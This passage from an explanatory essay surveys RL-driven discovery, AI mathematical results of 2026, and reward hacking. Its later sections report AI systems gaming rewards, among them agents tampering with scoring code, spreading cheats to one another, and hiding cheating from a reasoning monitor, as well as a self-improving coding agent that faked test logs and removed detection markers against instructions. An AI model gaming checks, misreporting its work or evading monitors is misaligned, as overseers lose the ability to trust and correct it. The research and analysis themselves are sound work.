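| Yes | Favours the best, fixed β | 1,484 |
| Yes | Favours the best, adjusted β | 1,203 |

Without a stock of earlier solutions, RL made almost no difference. Reusing solutions without training reduced the time by more than 60%, to 2,061 microseconds, and training with the special objective then reduced it by another 42%, to 1,203 microseconds. The second reduction is therefore the fairest measure of what RL added, and without it TTT-Discover would not have beaten the best human kernel.

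This is good evidence that training can help on a single problem and that the choice of objective matters a lot. But each figure comes from one run on one task, and training uses extra computation that the search without training could have used to try more solutions.

ThetaEvolve, which appeared shortly before TTT-Discover, also trains a model by RL on a single problem. For comparison, Yuksekgonul and colleagues ran TTT-Discover with a model of the same size, 8 billion parameters. On the first autocorrelation inequality, where lower is better, TTT-Discover reached 1.50525 and ThetaEvolve 1.50681. On the second, where higher is better, they reached 0.9472 and 0.9468. TTT-Discover made fewer attempts and used a model reported to be weaker, so its objective and choice of starting points probably helped. ThetaEvolve did better on the first inequality, reaching 1.50314, when it started from AlphaEvolve's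 record construction.

### Simple sampling as a rival

Gideoni, Risi and Gal (2026), in *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution*, tested whether evolution systems need to be so complex. They compared ShinkaEvolve, one such system, with two simple methods on nine of AlphaEvolve's mathematics problems, with a budget of $20 per problem for each method. The first method asks a language model for many independent programs and keeps the best. The second shows the model randomly chosen earlier programs that ran successfully, regardless of their scores, and asks for new ones.

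Independent sampling matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on four of the nine problems, and the second method did so on six. The second method also matched or beat AlphaEvolve's published results on four, probably at a much lower cost. Gideoni and colleagues ran ShinkaEvolve only once per problem, so another run might have given different results. They probably didn't put it at a disadvantage deliberately, since Risi works at Sakana AI and one of ShinkaEvolve's developers helped with the runs.

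The simple methods did much worse than AlphaEvolve on one problem, which asks how many equal spheres can touch a central sphere in 11 dimensions. They found arrangements with 438 spheres and ShinkaEvolve found one with 402, while AlphaEvolve had found one with 593. AlphaEvolve's larger budget and the expert knowledge built into its setup may explain the difference. In Novikov and colleagues' own tests, AlphaEvolve did worse on this problem when each prompt contained the original program instead of improved ones.

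Changing the problem had a larger effect than changing the search method. On the uncertainty inequality, AlphaEvolve and all three methods in the comparison improved the bound from 0.3523 to 0.3521. Gideoni and colleagues then rewrote the problem so that programs could search a larger class of functions more easily. All three methods then reached 0.3482, a further improvement about 20 times as large as the first. None of the systems could have made this change, because people define the problem and write the evaluator before the search begins.

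Hints from people matter too. ShinkaEvolve's standard prompt for packing circles into a square includes expert advice about where to put them. It found its best known result in all three runs with that prompt, but in only one of three with a plain prompt. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) reports that experts spent many months working out the constraints and rewards that would lead AlphaEvolve to valid solutions. So some of the credit for these discoveries belongs to the people who set up the problems.

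Gideoni and colleagues also tested systems that write scaffolds, programs that organise a model's calls when it answers a question. The scaffolds' accuracy was more than ten percentage points lower on a later year's competition questions than on the questions used to select them. Taking the most common of several answers from the model lost only about five points. The later questions were probably harder, but the search had also picked scaffolds that did well partly by luck. Gideoni and colleagues repeated the evaluation ten times and found no clear difference between the scaffolds from ShinkaEvolve and those from random sampling. A system that uses a small, noisy test to choose changes to itself could also pick changes that did well partly by luck.

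Other researchers find that careful design helps. Assumpção, Ferreira and colleagues (2025) report in *CODEEVOLVE* that their system beat ShinkaEvolve and the open-source version of AlphaEvolve on six of nine problem instances with the same model and budget. They credit the way its components work together. But beating other elaborate systems doesn't show that the extra parts are better than simple sampling. Gideoni and colleagues cite 2026 work by George Tsoukalas and others in which a very simple system was competitive with AlphaEvolve at finding proofs for open problems. Those experiments cost hundreds of dollars each, so the finding is not limited to small budgets.

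### Carrying experience to the next problem

TTT-Discover starts each new problem with the original model, so it loses whatever it learned from the last one. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *EVOLUTION FINE-TUNING*, tried to make such experience reusable. They ran an evolution system on 371 optimisation tasks and collected about 156,000 steps, each containing an earlier solution, feedback on it and a proposed replacement. They then trained models with 2 to 9 billion parameters on these steps to propose better replacements.

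The trained models did 10.22% better on average than the originals on 22 held-out tasks. Increasing the number of training tasks from 15 to 355 also improved these results, which suggests that the models had learned something general about improving solutions. The results also depended on the choice of training examples. When an 8-billion-parameter model learned only from steps that had improved a solution, its bound on the Erdős problem improved from 0.4036 to 0.3812. When it also learned from unsuccessful steps, the bound worsened to 0.4921.

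Practice also helped when Lee and colleagues combined it with RL on a single problem. Their model matched the best known results on two circle-packing problems and beat the version without practice on the Erdős problem. This is closer to recursive self-improvement than TTT-Discover alone, because the training improves the part of the system that proposes changes. But the examples came from a much larger, 397-billion-parameter model, so the smaller models may mostly have learned what the larger one could already do. A stronger test would be to train a model on its own search steps, then run a swap test between the old and new versions on unfamiliar problems.

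## The mathematical results of 2026

During 2026, AI models solved mathematical problems that experts had failed to solve for decades. Nobody knew the answers beforehand, so these results can't be rediscoveries, like the known chess openings that AlphaZero found again. It is less clear whether the methods were also new, and how much RL contributed to finding them.

### Points exactly one unit apart

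In 1946 the mathematician Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among *n* points in a plane can be exactly 1 unit apart. Points spaced 1 unit apart on a line give *n* − 1 pairs, and a square grid with the same spacing gives about 2*n*. Erdős did better by shrinking the grid until a longer distance became 1. For example, two grid points are √65 spacings apart if one is 8 across and 1 up from the other, or 7 across and 4 up. Each point far from the edge has 16 others at this distance, in all directions. If the grid is shrunk so that √65 spacings equal 1 unit, a large grid has about 8*n* pairs.

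Some longer distances allow more steps, but they need a larger grid, so the number of pairs per point grows very slowly. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement does much better, meaning that for any fixed δ above zero, every arrangement has fewer than *n*^(1+δ) pairs once *n* is large enough.

In May OpenAI (2026) announced that an internal model had disproved the unit distance conjecture. The model's construction gives at least *n*^(1+δ) pairs of points at distance 1 for infinitely many *n*, and the mathematician Will Sawin showed that δ can be 0.014. *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026) explains and simplifies the proof.

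Grid points correspond to numbers of the form *a* + *bi*, where *a* and *b* are whole numbers and *i* is the square root of −1. The model replaced these with a series of more complicated number systems, each of which forms a regular lattice in a space with many dimensions. The construction projects the lattice points in a bounded region onto a plane. It uses steps between lattice points that still have length 1 after the projection.

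Each extra dimension multiplies both the number of points and the number of unit steps. Suppose, with made-up figures, that it multiplied the points by 1,000 and the usable steps from each point by 2. Then *f* dimensions would give *n* = 1,000^*f* points, each with 2^*f*, or about *n*^0.1, usable steps. The number of pairs one unit apart would then grow like *n*^1.1, faster than Erdős thought possible.

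Sawin explains why people could easily miss this. The natural way to generalise Erdős's grid is to pick one number system and take more and more points from it. Every such system gives the same bound as the grid, so there is no sign that changing the system would help. Jacob Tsimerman, a co-author of the paper, had briefly looked for a counterexample using number systems of limited complexity. He also considered letting the complexity grow, but found that daunting.

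The mathematicians mostly describe the proof as an ingenious use of known tools. Existing theorems guaranteed that suitable number systems exist, and researchers had already used similar ones to design codes and pack spheres. Timothy Gowers guessed that an expert would have needed only a fairly short series of hints to find the proof, starting with "look for a counterexample". He would still have recommended the proof to a leading journal without hesitation. Melanie Matchett Wood thinks that a group with the right expertise could have found the counterexample in a similar amount of time, but that such a group had no particular reason to look for one.

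Arul Shankar credited the model with "original ingenious ideas", but Sébastien Bubeck, who leads OpenAI's work on mathematics, said in Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI's biggest math breakthrough yet* that it "did not invent something fundamentally new that nobody saw coming". Both can be right if seeing that a known tool applies to a distant problem counts as an original idea. In the terms mathematicians use to describe their methods, though, the proof looks more like a new combination of known tools than a new concept.

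### The Jacobian conjecture

A polynomial map turns one list of numbers into another using only addition, subtraction and multiplication. Its Jacobian determinant measures how much it stretches volumes near each point. If the determinant is never zero, the map sends points that are close together to different places. The Jacobian conjecture, open since 1939, was that if the determinant is a nonzero constant, the map sends no two points anywhere to the same place, and another polynomial map can undo it.

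In July, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, posted a counterexample found with the company's model Claude Fable 5, as Monash Lens' *‘hello there the jacobian conjecture is false thanx’* recounts. With *s* = 1 + *xy*, the map turns (*x*, *y*, *z*) into three new coordinates:

*s*³*z* + *y*²*s*(4 + 3*xy*)

*y* + 3*xs*²*z* + 3*xy*²(4 + 3*xy*)

2*x* − 3*x*²*y* − *x*³*z*

The determinant is −2 everywhere, yet the map sends (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) to the same point, (−1/4, 0, 0). For the second of these points, the last coordinate of the image is 2 + 4.5 − 6.5 = 0.

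The mathematician Terence Tao (2026), in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample*, thinks brute force would be highly unlikely to find such a map. The determinant is constant only if 1,329 coefficients cancel, while a general polynomial of this degree has only 120 coefficients to adjust.

Tao explains the counterexample through factoring. There are three ways to split the cubic (*t* − 1)(*t* − 2)(*t* − 3) into a linear factor and a quadratic one, so multiplication sends three different pairs of factors to the same cubic. But if the cubic changes slightly, its roots move only slightly, so it stays clear which root belonged to the linear factor. Multiplication is therefore reversible near each pair but not overall, as a counterexample requires.

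The pairs must also form ordinary three-dimensional space after a polynomial change of coordinates. Tao shows by calculation that they do if we restrict them in the right way, but has no fully satisfying geometric explanation.

The explanation by factoring came after the map and doesn't show how Fable found it, though the counterexample may seem simple in hindsight because factoring is so familiar. According to *Divisors in projective bundles over the projective line* (2026), Andy Jiang posted a geometric explanation a day after the announcement, also with the help of AI. Gao (2026), in *Counterexamples to the Jacobian conjecture in dimensions greater than two*, then used the construction to produce counterexamples in every higher dimension. People can therefore understand the idea and build on it, even though they missed it for decades. The conjecture is still open in two dimensions.

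### Faster Fourier transforms

A Fourier transform turns *n* samples of a signal, such as a sound, into the strengths of *n* frequencies. Each strength is a weighted sum of all the samples, so calculating them one by one takes about *n*² operations. The fast Fourier transform (FFT), published in 1965, transforms the even-numbered and odd-numbered samples separately and combines the results. It splits each half in the same way, and so on. This takes about *n* log *n* operations, or about 20 million instead of a trillion for a million samples.

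In October OpenAI published an algorithm that needs slightly fewer steps. In *The Mathocalypse*, the complexity theorist Scott Aaronson (2026) gives its running time as roughly *n* (log *n*)^0.9999999999999 and does not expect anyone to use the algorithm in practice soon. OpenAI also published a similar improvement for multiplying whole numbers.

In November OpenAI proved that the minimum number of operations is about *n*√(log *n*) for circuits in which each operation forms a weighted sum of two values. *The FFT Is Not Optimal, OpenAI Claims* (Maier, 2026) outlines the method. The method starts with a related transform that uses only plus and minus signs, and it processes many inputs together with their signs shifted. A polynomial of fairly low degree then gives the exact result in almost every position, and a separate calculation corrects the rest.

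For a million samples, log *n* is about 20 and its square root is about 4.5, so the saving is at most a factor of four or five. Even that estimate excludes the time spent moving data, which is much of the running time of real programs. The discovery is therefore unlikely to make AI training cheaper.

David Harvey co-wrote the 2021 multiplication algorithm that the October one builds on. In *On the recently proposed o(n log n) integer multiplication algorithm* (2026), Harvey calls the new ideas brilliant and notes that most experts had thought *n* log *n* was optimal. Harvey considers the improvement enormous by the standards of the field, despite the tiny change in the exponent. But after two weeks of hard work with help from Claude Fable, Harvey understood only a small part of the paper describing the new algorithm. The algorithm extends a known one, but a leading expert could not easily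 have worked out the extension.

### Less familiar ideas

The October release contained 372 groups of results, including a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that many optimisation problems are hard to solve even approximately. Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked towards a proof for many years, told Aaronson that this one uses a completely new kind of code, and called it "some alien craziness". The proof is a better candidate for a new idea than the unit distance proof, because its central object was unfamiliar to a specialist. But Moshkovitz also found the paper almost impossible to read without AI, so some of the strangeness may come from the writing.

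Proofs of VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP, came from Anthropic and OpenAI on the same day in November. They seem to use similar techniques, ending in what Aaronson (2026) calls "the oldest trick in the book" in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*.

### What the companies have disclosed

OpenAI described the model behind the unit distance proof as a new general-purpose reasoning model. The company had not trained it specifically for mathematics or built a system around it to search through proof strategies. OpenAI's announcement does not mention RL.

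In Sequoia Capital's *OpenAI’s IMO Team on Why Models Are Finally Solving Elite-Level Math*, the team behind OpenAI's 2025 entry for the International Mathematical Olympiad credited the model's performance to general-purpose RL and extra computation while it works on a problem. The 2026 models probably used RL too, but this does not show how much RL contributed to any particular proof.

Pre-training matters because the unit distance proof relied on specialised theorems that the model almost certainly learned from human writing. Victor Wang, one of the mathematicians who examined the proof, thinks the chain of thought (the text the model wrote while working) indicates that the model used earlier papers on the same number systems. Wood criticises the model's paper for not citing closely related work.

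How the model searches also matters. Shankar found that in its chain of thought, the model went quickly through a wide range of ideas, mostly for counterexamples, and became methodical once it reached the crucial idea. RL could plausibly have taught the model this behaviour. But no published test has given the same model without RL an equal number of attempts, and experiments on smaller models have given conflicting results about how much RL adds to what repeated sampling can find.

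People also chose the problems. OpenAI gave its model about 4,000 for the October release, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026). Dent (2026) reports in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* that most of the results came from a single prompt to a single agent, so people did not guide the model through each proof. Still, a list of about 4,000 problems gives a model many chances to find ones that suit it. When OpenAI published ten earlier results in August, its researcher Noam Brown said that it had also tried other major problems without success, according to Zvi's *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*.

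*Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz, 2026) reports that Alpöge credited the mathematician Akhil Mathew with prompting the question behind the counterexample. The choice of question mattered because most people who believed the conjecture would have looked for a proof instead.

### How AlphaProof learns from variants

DeepMind's AlphaProof shows more clearly what RL can do for proofs, because its developers published the method. *Olympiad-Level Formal Mathematical Reasoning with Reinforcement Learning* (Hubert, Mehta et al., 2025) describes a system inspired by AlphaZero that writes proofs in Lean. A program first translated millions of problems from ordinary mathematical language into Lean. AlphaProof then tried to prove them and learned from the attempts that Lean accepted.

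For the hardest problems, AlphaProof continues to train after it receives the question. It generates millions of variants of the problem and learns by trying to solve them. If the original statement covers all whole numbers, for example, a variant might cover only the even ones. AlphaProof can learn from variants it sometimes proves, even if every attempt at the original fails. This practice can make it more likely to prove the original, without anyone having to know the solution.

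AlphaProof and the geometry system AlphaGeometry together solved four of the six problems from the 2024 Olympiad. Nature Asia (2025) describes this as equivalent to a silver medal, but notes that AlphaProof still had limitations on other kinds of difficult problem. Olympiad problems have known solutions, so this result is evidence that the training method works, not that it finds new mathematics. It also does not show that the 2026 models learned in the same way. The unit distance model wrote its proof in ordinary mathematical language, and others later translated it into Lean.

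### Why exact checking helps

Mathematics suits RL because a computer can check a formal proof however it was found. Like the rules of Go, the proof checker Lean can provide a reward for a method that no human expert would have recommended. In *DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5*, Xin, Ren and colleagues (2025) used Lean's verification results directly as the reward for training a language model.

A checker also works on proofs far too long for people to read. In November, Anthropic's models proved the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis, a famous conjecture related to the distribution of prime numbers, in 17.4 million lines of Lean code, as Aaronson (2026) reports in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*. Practice problems are plentiful too, since a program that mistranslates a problem into Lean may still produce a precise statement that a system can try to prove or disprove.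 A mistranslated history exam question would be much more likely to teach the system something false.

Proofs in ordinary language do not have all these advantages. In *Our First Proof submissions* (2026), OpenAI says that research-level arguments are hard to verify without expert review. Wood warns that it will often be easier for an AI to convince people that it has a proof than to find a correct one. If another model judges the proofs during training, a persuasive mistake could earn the same reward as a correct argument.

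Lean removes most of that risk, but people still have to decide which statement it should check and which earlier results it may assume. *Beyond the Library* (2026) presents a 14,831-line Lean version of the unit distance proof that assumes two theorems from earlier work. Its developers compared both theorems with the original sources by hand. Harvey likewise wanted an expert to check the definitions and the main statement in any formal proof of the multiplication result, because a proof checker would also accept a flawless proof of the wrong statement.

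## Exploiting the reward instead of doing the task

Most rewards are much less exact than a proof checker. When the measured reward differs from what people want, RL may find a method that earns the reward but defeats the purpose of the task. Researchers call this reward hacking. It comes from the same trial and error that found new moves in Go, and it often surprises the designers just as much.

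### Three early examples

OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an RL agent that played CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game. OpenAI wanted the agent to finish the race quickly and used the game's score as the reward, assuming that an agent with a high score would also finish the race. But players score by hitting targets along the route. The agent found a lagoon where it could turn in circles and hit the same three targets each time they reappeared. Its boat repeatedly caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, but the agent still scored 20% higher on average than human players.

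In the Atari game Q\*bert, the player jumps between platforms, avoids enemies and completes one level after another. In *Back to Basics*, Chrabaszcz, Loshchilov and Hutter (2018) wanted networks that played such games well, and they measured success in points. They used an evolution strategy, not RL, and tested 798 randomly altered copies of a network in each round.

One of the resulting networks completed the first level of Q\*bert and then jumped around, apparently at random. The platforms blinked and the score climbed to nearly a million, but the game never moved on to the second level. The researchers did not know why. They call such scores unprecedented, so the bug was probably unknown until then. It was also unreliable, since the same network scored poorly in 22 of 30 test games. Another network stayed within the rules but also stopped completing levels. It kept jumping to its death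 so that an enemy would follow, and the points for killing the enemy earned back the lost life.

*Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues, 2019) tested whether competition alone would lead RL agents to skills that people would recognise, such as using tools. Two teams of agents played hide-and-seek in a simulated space with boxes and ramps. The hiders earned 1 when all of them were hidden and −1 when a seeker could see any of them, and the seekers earned the opposite.

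In OpenAI's hide-and-seek experiment, the hiders learned to build shelters from boxes after about 25 million games. After another 75 million, the seekers learned to climb in using ramps, and the hiders soon learned to lock the ramps far away. The researchers expected no further strategies, but after 380 million games in total, the seekers learned to climb from a locked ramp onto a box and "surf" it to the shelter. This worked because the simulator let agents push themselves along without touching the ground, so an agent that held the box beneath it could carry the box along. *Emergent tool use* acknowledges that OpenAI's researchers did not know their environment supported some of these strategies.

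Box surfing is a less clear case of exploiting the reward than the boat race, because the seekers did find the hiders, which is what the reward was meant to encourage. The flaw was in the simulated physics. Box surfing is a clever technique that nobody had thought of if the purpose is to win the game, but it is useless if the purpose is to learn skills that would work in the physical world.

### Why stronger search finds more flaws

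Suppose one attempt in 1,000 exploits a flaw in the grader and gets full marks, while honest attempts score less. A search that makes 10 attempts has a 1% chance of finding the flaw. With 1,000 attempts the chance is 63%, and with 5,000 it is over 99%. Once the search finds the flaw, a policy gradient update makes the exploit more likely, just as it would an honest success, because the update depends only on the reward.

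Careful design can remove individual flaws, but *Defining and Characterizing Reward Gaming* proves that a general guarantee against reward gaming is almost impossible. A pair of rewards is "hackable" if some change in behaviour raises one and lowers the other. If a system can adopt any policy, including random mixtures of behaviours, two rewards that rank policies differently are always hackable unless one gives every policy the same score. For example, suppose the measured reward increases to the north and the true reward increases to the north-east. A step to the west-north-west then raises the measured reward and lowers the true one.

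The theorem does not show that training will take such a step. If a system can choose only among a finite set of policies, there are always different rewards that can safely replace each other. But a method that searches more widely has more chances to find a harmful step.

### Over-optimisation

A reward can also be slightly wrong almost everywhere, with no single bug to find. Companies often train language models with a reward model, a network that predicts which answers people would prefer. Training a language model to score higher on these predictions improves its answers at first. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) defines over-optimisation as beginning when a higher measured reward means a lower true one.

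*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) describes an experiment that measured this. Asking people to judge every answer would have cost too much, so the researchers used a "gold" reward model in their place. They trained other reward models on its judgements, optimised language models against those, and checked the results with the gold model. The gold score first rose and then fell. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) gives the curve for RL as

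R(*d*) = *d* · (α − β log *d*)

R is the true quality. The distance *d* is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far the model's probabilities have moved from where they started. α and β depend on the reward model's size and training data. With made-up values of 1 for α and 0.5 for β, the curve looks like this:

| Distance *d* | True quality R |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 |
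| 2.7 | 1.36 (the peak) |
| 5 | 0.98 |
| 7.4 | 0.00 |
| 10 | −1.51 |

Someone who watched only the measured reward would see it keep rising and would have no reason to stop at 2.7.

The 2022 experiment compared RL with drawing many answers and keeping the one with the highest measured reward. The relationship between measured and true reward was similar for both methods, which fits the Q\*bert case, where a method other than RL found the bug. A penalty for moving away from the original model did not measurably improve true quality at a given distance from that model. The later paper found the same curve for methods that learn from people's preferences without a separate reward model. Another AI model judged true quality in both studies, so the exact numbers might differ with human judges.

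### Sakana AI's CUDA kernels

Reward hacking is particularly damaging if a system uses its own results to improve itself. In February 2025 the company Sakana AI presented a system for speeding up AI software. *The AI CUDA Engineer* (Lange, Prasad and colleagues, 2025) describes how the system uses language models to turn code written in PyTorch, a common machine-learning library, into CUDA kernels for Nvidia's chips. The system keeps a record of its optimised kernels and later combines parts of them (Clark, 2025, *Import AI 401*). Sakana reported that some kernels ran 10 to 100 times as fast as the PyTorch versions.

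Outsiders found problems within days. According to Kowatek's *Sakana walks back claims*, a repost of a TechCrunch report, one user measured a threefold slowdown instead of a speed-up. Lucas Beyer of OpenAI found a bug in the code and pointed out that Sakana's two benchmark runs had given wildly different results, which should have been a warning. Sakana then acknowledged its system had exploited flaws in the evaluation code. In a statement quoted in *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains*, the company apologised, said it had closed many of the loopholes and promised to revise the paper.

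Some of the kernels were valid, and Clark still found some of the results impressive. But a closed self-improvement loop would have had no outsiders to check the results. If the loop had adopted a kernel that it measured as 10 times faster but was actually three times slower, that step would have taken 30 times as long as expected. Later kernels could also have inherited the flaw, because the system reuses its earlier results.

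Models have also gamed the tests in a widely used kernel benchmark. *KernelBench v0.1*, from Stanford's Scaling Intelligence Lab, describes repairs to the benchmark and recommends checking whether a claimed speed is physically possible. For example, a kernel that has to read 2 gigabytes from memory that delivers 2,000 gigabytes a second needs at least a millisecond. The evaluation organisation METR had tried to make its software and AI research tasks robust to cheating, but its *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) reports that frontier models still tampered with the scoring.

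### How often current agents cheat

In December 2026, the security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of its safety tests. It measures how often agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the rates among 20 models ranged from 0.8% of runs for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. The benchmark defines cheating broadly, so it includes harmful actions that don't involve fooling a grader. In one example, an agent that was supposed to free up storage space deleted a large file that another team was still using.

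The low rates are good evidence that developers can make cheating rare in ordinary use, but they are less reassuring for a system that makes thousands of attempts and keeps the best. If 0.8% of TTT-Discover's 25,600 attempts at a problem involved cheating, that would be about 205, and the search would keep building on any that the evaluator scored highly.

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) found in 17 experiments that agents can also learn to cheat from one another. The agents worked on programming problems with a faulty test that no correct program could pass. Their instructions were not to cheat and to report any task they could not complete. In some experiments they could also see a record of their teammates' work, which marked each program as accepted or rejected. The table gives results from three experiments with one OpenAI model.

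| What the agent saw | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| No teammates' work | 7% |
| Only honest work | 4% |
| A cheat marked as accepted | 94% |
| A cheat after an AI reviewer had judged it | 34% |

The reviewer had rejected all but one of the 172 cheats in the last row, so catching cheats did not stop cheating from spreading. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. The effect varied between models. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat.

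These rates probably overstate how often agents cheat in normal work, because no agent could pass the faulty tests honestly and Vaid planted the first cheat in most experiments. The agents' weights did not change, so this was not RL. But systems such as AlphaEvolve also show a model earlier solutions with their scores, and a cheat with a high score could spread in the same way. The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* describes similar copying among agents writing mathematical proofs. One agent found a flaw in the grading program. The program then added false proofs to a shared library, and other agents copied them.

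### Hidden tests and separate graders

A hidden test checks a solution on cases that the system never saw while working. Vaid recommends marking work as accepted only after it passes such tests, though this was not tested in the experiments. *Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents* uses held-out tasks to detect when an agent's measured gains are not real, in GPU kernels and other algorithms. Hidden tests become less useful each time researchers use the results to choose between versions, because they can end up choosing a version that only suits those particular tests.

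*EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) compared three ways to detect cheating on programming problems: hidden tests, a separate language model that judges the work, and a program that checks whether the agent has edited the test files. The language model was very good at catching clear cases, and the other two methods added little. The evidence is weaker for less clear cases. The UK AI Security Institute also uses a language model to find cheating in its evaluations, but treats the results as lower bounds because the model can miss some cases.

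A separate grader may stop being reliable if its verdict becomes part of the reward. Vaid cites a 2025 experiment by Bowen Baker and others in which a monitor could detect cheating by reading a model's reasoning. When the researchers added the monitor's verdict to the training reward and optimised strongly, the models kept cheating but their reasoning no longer revealed it. Keeping at least one grader out of training is therefore safer.

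Making the task environment more secure also helps. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) tested 13 frontier models on tasks with natural opportunities for shortcuts. According to its conference page, simple changes to the environment cut the rate of exploits by 5.7 percentage points, a relative drop of 88%, without making the models less successful at the tasks. But models that almost never cheated on the standard tasks cheated more often on harder versions. This matters for discovery because systems that look for unknown methods work on problems where honest success is rare.

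Telling models not to cheat is less dependable. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) gave 22 models this instruction on a cybersecurity test. Stricter instructions reduced cheating by about three-quarters overall, but some models still cheated, and a few cheated more.

### Better rewards

Designers can also change the reward to better match what they want. In hide-and-seek, hiders sometimes took a box and ran away endlessly, as Packt Hub recounts. Baker and colleagues added a penalty of 10 for going too far outside the play area. Such a penalty works well for a known problem, but nobody could have written one for box surfing before it happened.

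The boat race needs a different correction. Its targets were a form of partial credit, and DeepMind (2020) warns that such credit can change which behaviour earns the most, unless it is "potential-based". In the simplest version, each move earns

Φ(new position) − Φ(old position)

where Φ measures progress, such as the distance travelled along the course. The boat would gain credit by moving forward and lose the same amount by moving back, so a full circle would earn nothing. This prevents endless circling, but somebody still has to choose a good measure of progress and reward the finish itself.

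OpenAI also suggested learning from human demonstrations in 2016, since most people would try to finish the race. That would probably have stopped the circling, but a system that only imitates people can't find methods that people don't know. Checks for unusual behaviour involve a similar trade-off. *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022) proposes comparing a new policy with a trusted policy of moderate ability and flagging the new one if it behaves abnormally. Such a check might have caught the circling boat, but it might also have flagged AlphaGo's move 37.

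## Agents that rewrite agents and training code

An AI agent combines a language model with a program called the harness, which determines what goes into the model's prompts, which tools the model can use and when the work is finished. The harness is ordinary code, so an agent that writes code can rewrite a harness, even its own. Such an agent can also edit the code that trains models.

Most systems that rewrite agents or training code use the same loop. An agent proposes a change, a program runs the changed version on a set of tasks and scores it, and the system keeps or discards it according to a rule. Later proposals build on the kept versions.

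Most of these loops do not use RL to update the model's weights. According to *Compile Once, Run Cheap* (2026), "recursive self-improvement" in work on software agents now refers to loops that improve something outside a frozen model, such as its prompts, tools or memory. This is still optimisation, because the loop tries many versions and keeps those that score well, as hill-climbing did in backgammon. But an RL update slightly changes the probability of many later actions, whereas a code change takes full effect at once. People can also read the new code, which is much easier than interpreting a change to billions of weights.

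### The Darwin Gödel Machine

The theoretical Gödel machine has to prove that a rewrite is beneficial before making it. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) replaced the proof with a test on programming problems.

The system starts with one simple coding agent that can run commands and edit files. In each iteration, it picks a parent from an archive of agents. The parent reads the logs of its own test runs, proposes a new feature and adds it to its own code. The system then tests the new agent on 10 tasks, and on more tasks if it does well. The new agent joins the archive if it runs and can still edit code, even if it scores lower than its parent.

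The system favours parents that have high scores and few children, but every agent in the archive has some chance of becoming a parent. A change that lowers the score at first may make a higher score possible later. Some ancestors of the best agent scored lower than their own parents, and a loop that kept only improvements would have discarded them.

After 80 iterations, the best agent solved 50.0% of tasks on SWE-bench, a set of problems from real software projects, compared with 20.0% for the first agent. A separate run on Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, raised the score from 14.2% to 30.7%. The language models' weights did not change. The Decoder reports that a single run on SWE-bench took two weeks.

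Sakana AI's *The Darwin Gödel Machine* lists some of the features that the system added to itself, including better tools for viewing and editing files, a check on each proposed fix, a record of failed attempts, and a procedure that generates several solutions and picks the best. These are sensible combinations of ideas that programmers already knew. Part of the gain may come from the extra computation used to generate several solutions for each task.

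The headline scores came from the same benchmark used to compare agents during the search, so lucky selection could have inflated them. However, the improvements carried over to other settings. An agent developed with Claude 3.5 Sonnet also did better when it ran on two other models, and an agent from a search that used only Python tasks also did better on tasks in Rust, C++ and Go.

### Whether a better programmer is a better improver

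Zhang and colleagues assume that an agent that is better at programming is also better at improving itself, since rewriting its own code is a programming task. To test whether self-improvement helped, they ran a version with the same kind of archive in which the original agent, which never improved, made every change. Sakana AI reports that this version did far worse than the full system. A version without the archive, which always modified the latest agent, also did worse.

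The result is good evidence that letting the improver change helps over a whole run. It doesn't show how much better the later improvers were, because the two versions soon had different agents to work on, and one version's agents might have been easier to improve.

Programming ability also appears to be an imperfect guide to an agent's potential for self-improvement. *Huxley-Gödel Machine* describes a system that rates an agent by its descendants' scores instead of its own. The system outperformed earlier self-improving coding agents on SWE-bench and Polyglot, and took less time. If an agent's own score predicted its descendants' scores well, rating agents by their descendants' scores should have made little difference.

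People also still set the rules for choosing parents and admitting agents to the archive, and the Darwin Gödel Machine can't change them. Its designers suggest that later versions could change these rules and could also train new language models, which would cost far more.

### Faked tests and missing markers

The Darwin Gödel Machine also produced some reward hacking like that seen in other systems. In some cases, an agent wrote a fake log of its code passing tests the agent had never run. The log then became part of the agent's context, so the agent later treated the code as tested.

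The researchers asked the system to fix this problem and rewarded it for using tools honestly. Their scoring program relied on special markers to detect invented tool use. Many of the system's changes reduced the problem, but some removed the markers, although the researchers had told it not to. One of these changes earned a perfect score because the program could no longer detect invented tool use.

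The researchers caught this by reading the archive's record of every change. Having such a record is an advantage of editing code instead of weights, but only if people have time to read it. In a loop that accepted changes on the score alone, the agent without markers would have looked like the best one.

### How AIDE² rewrites a research agent

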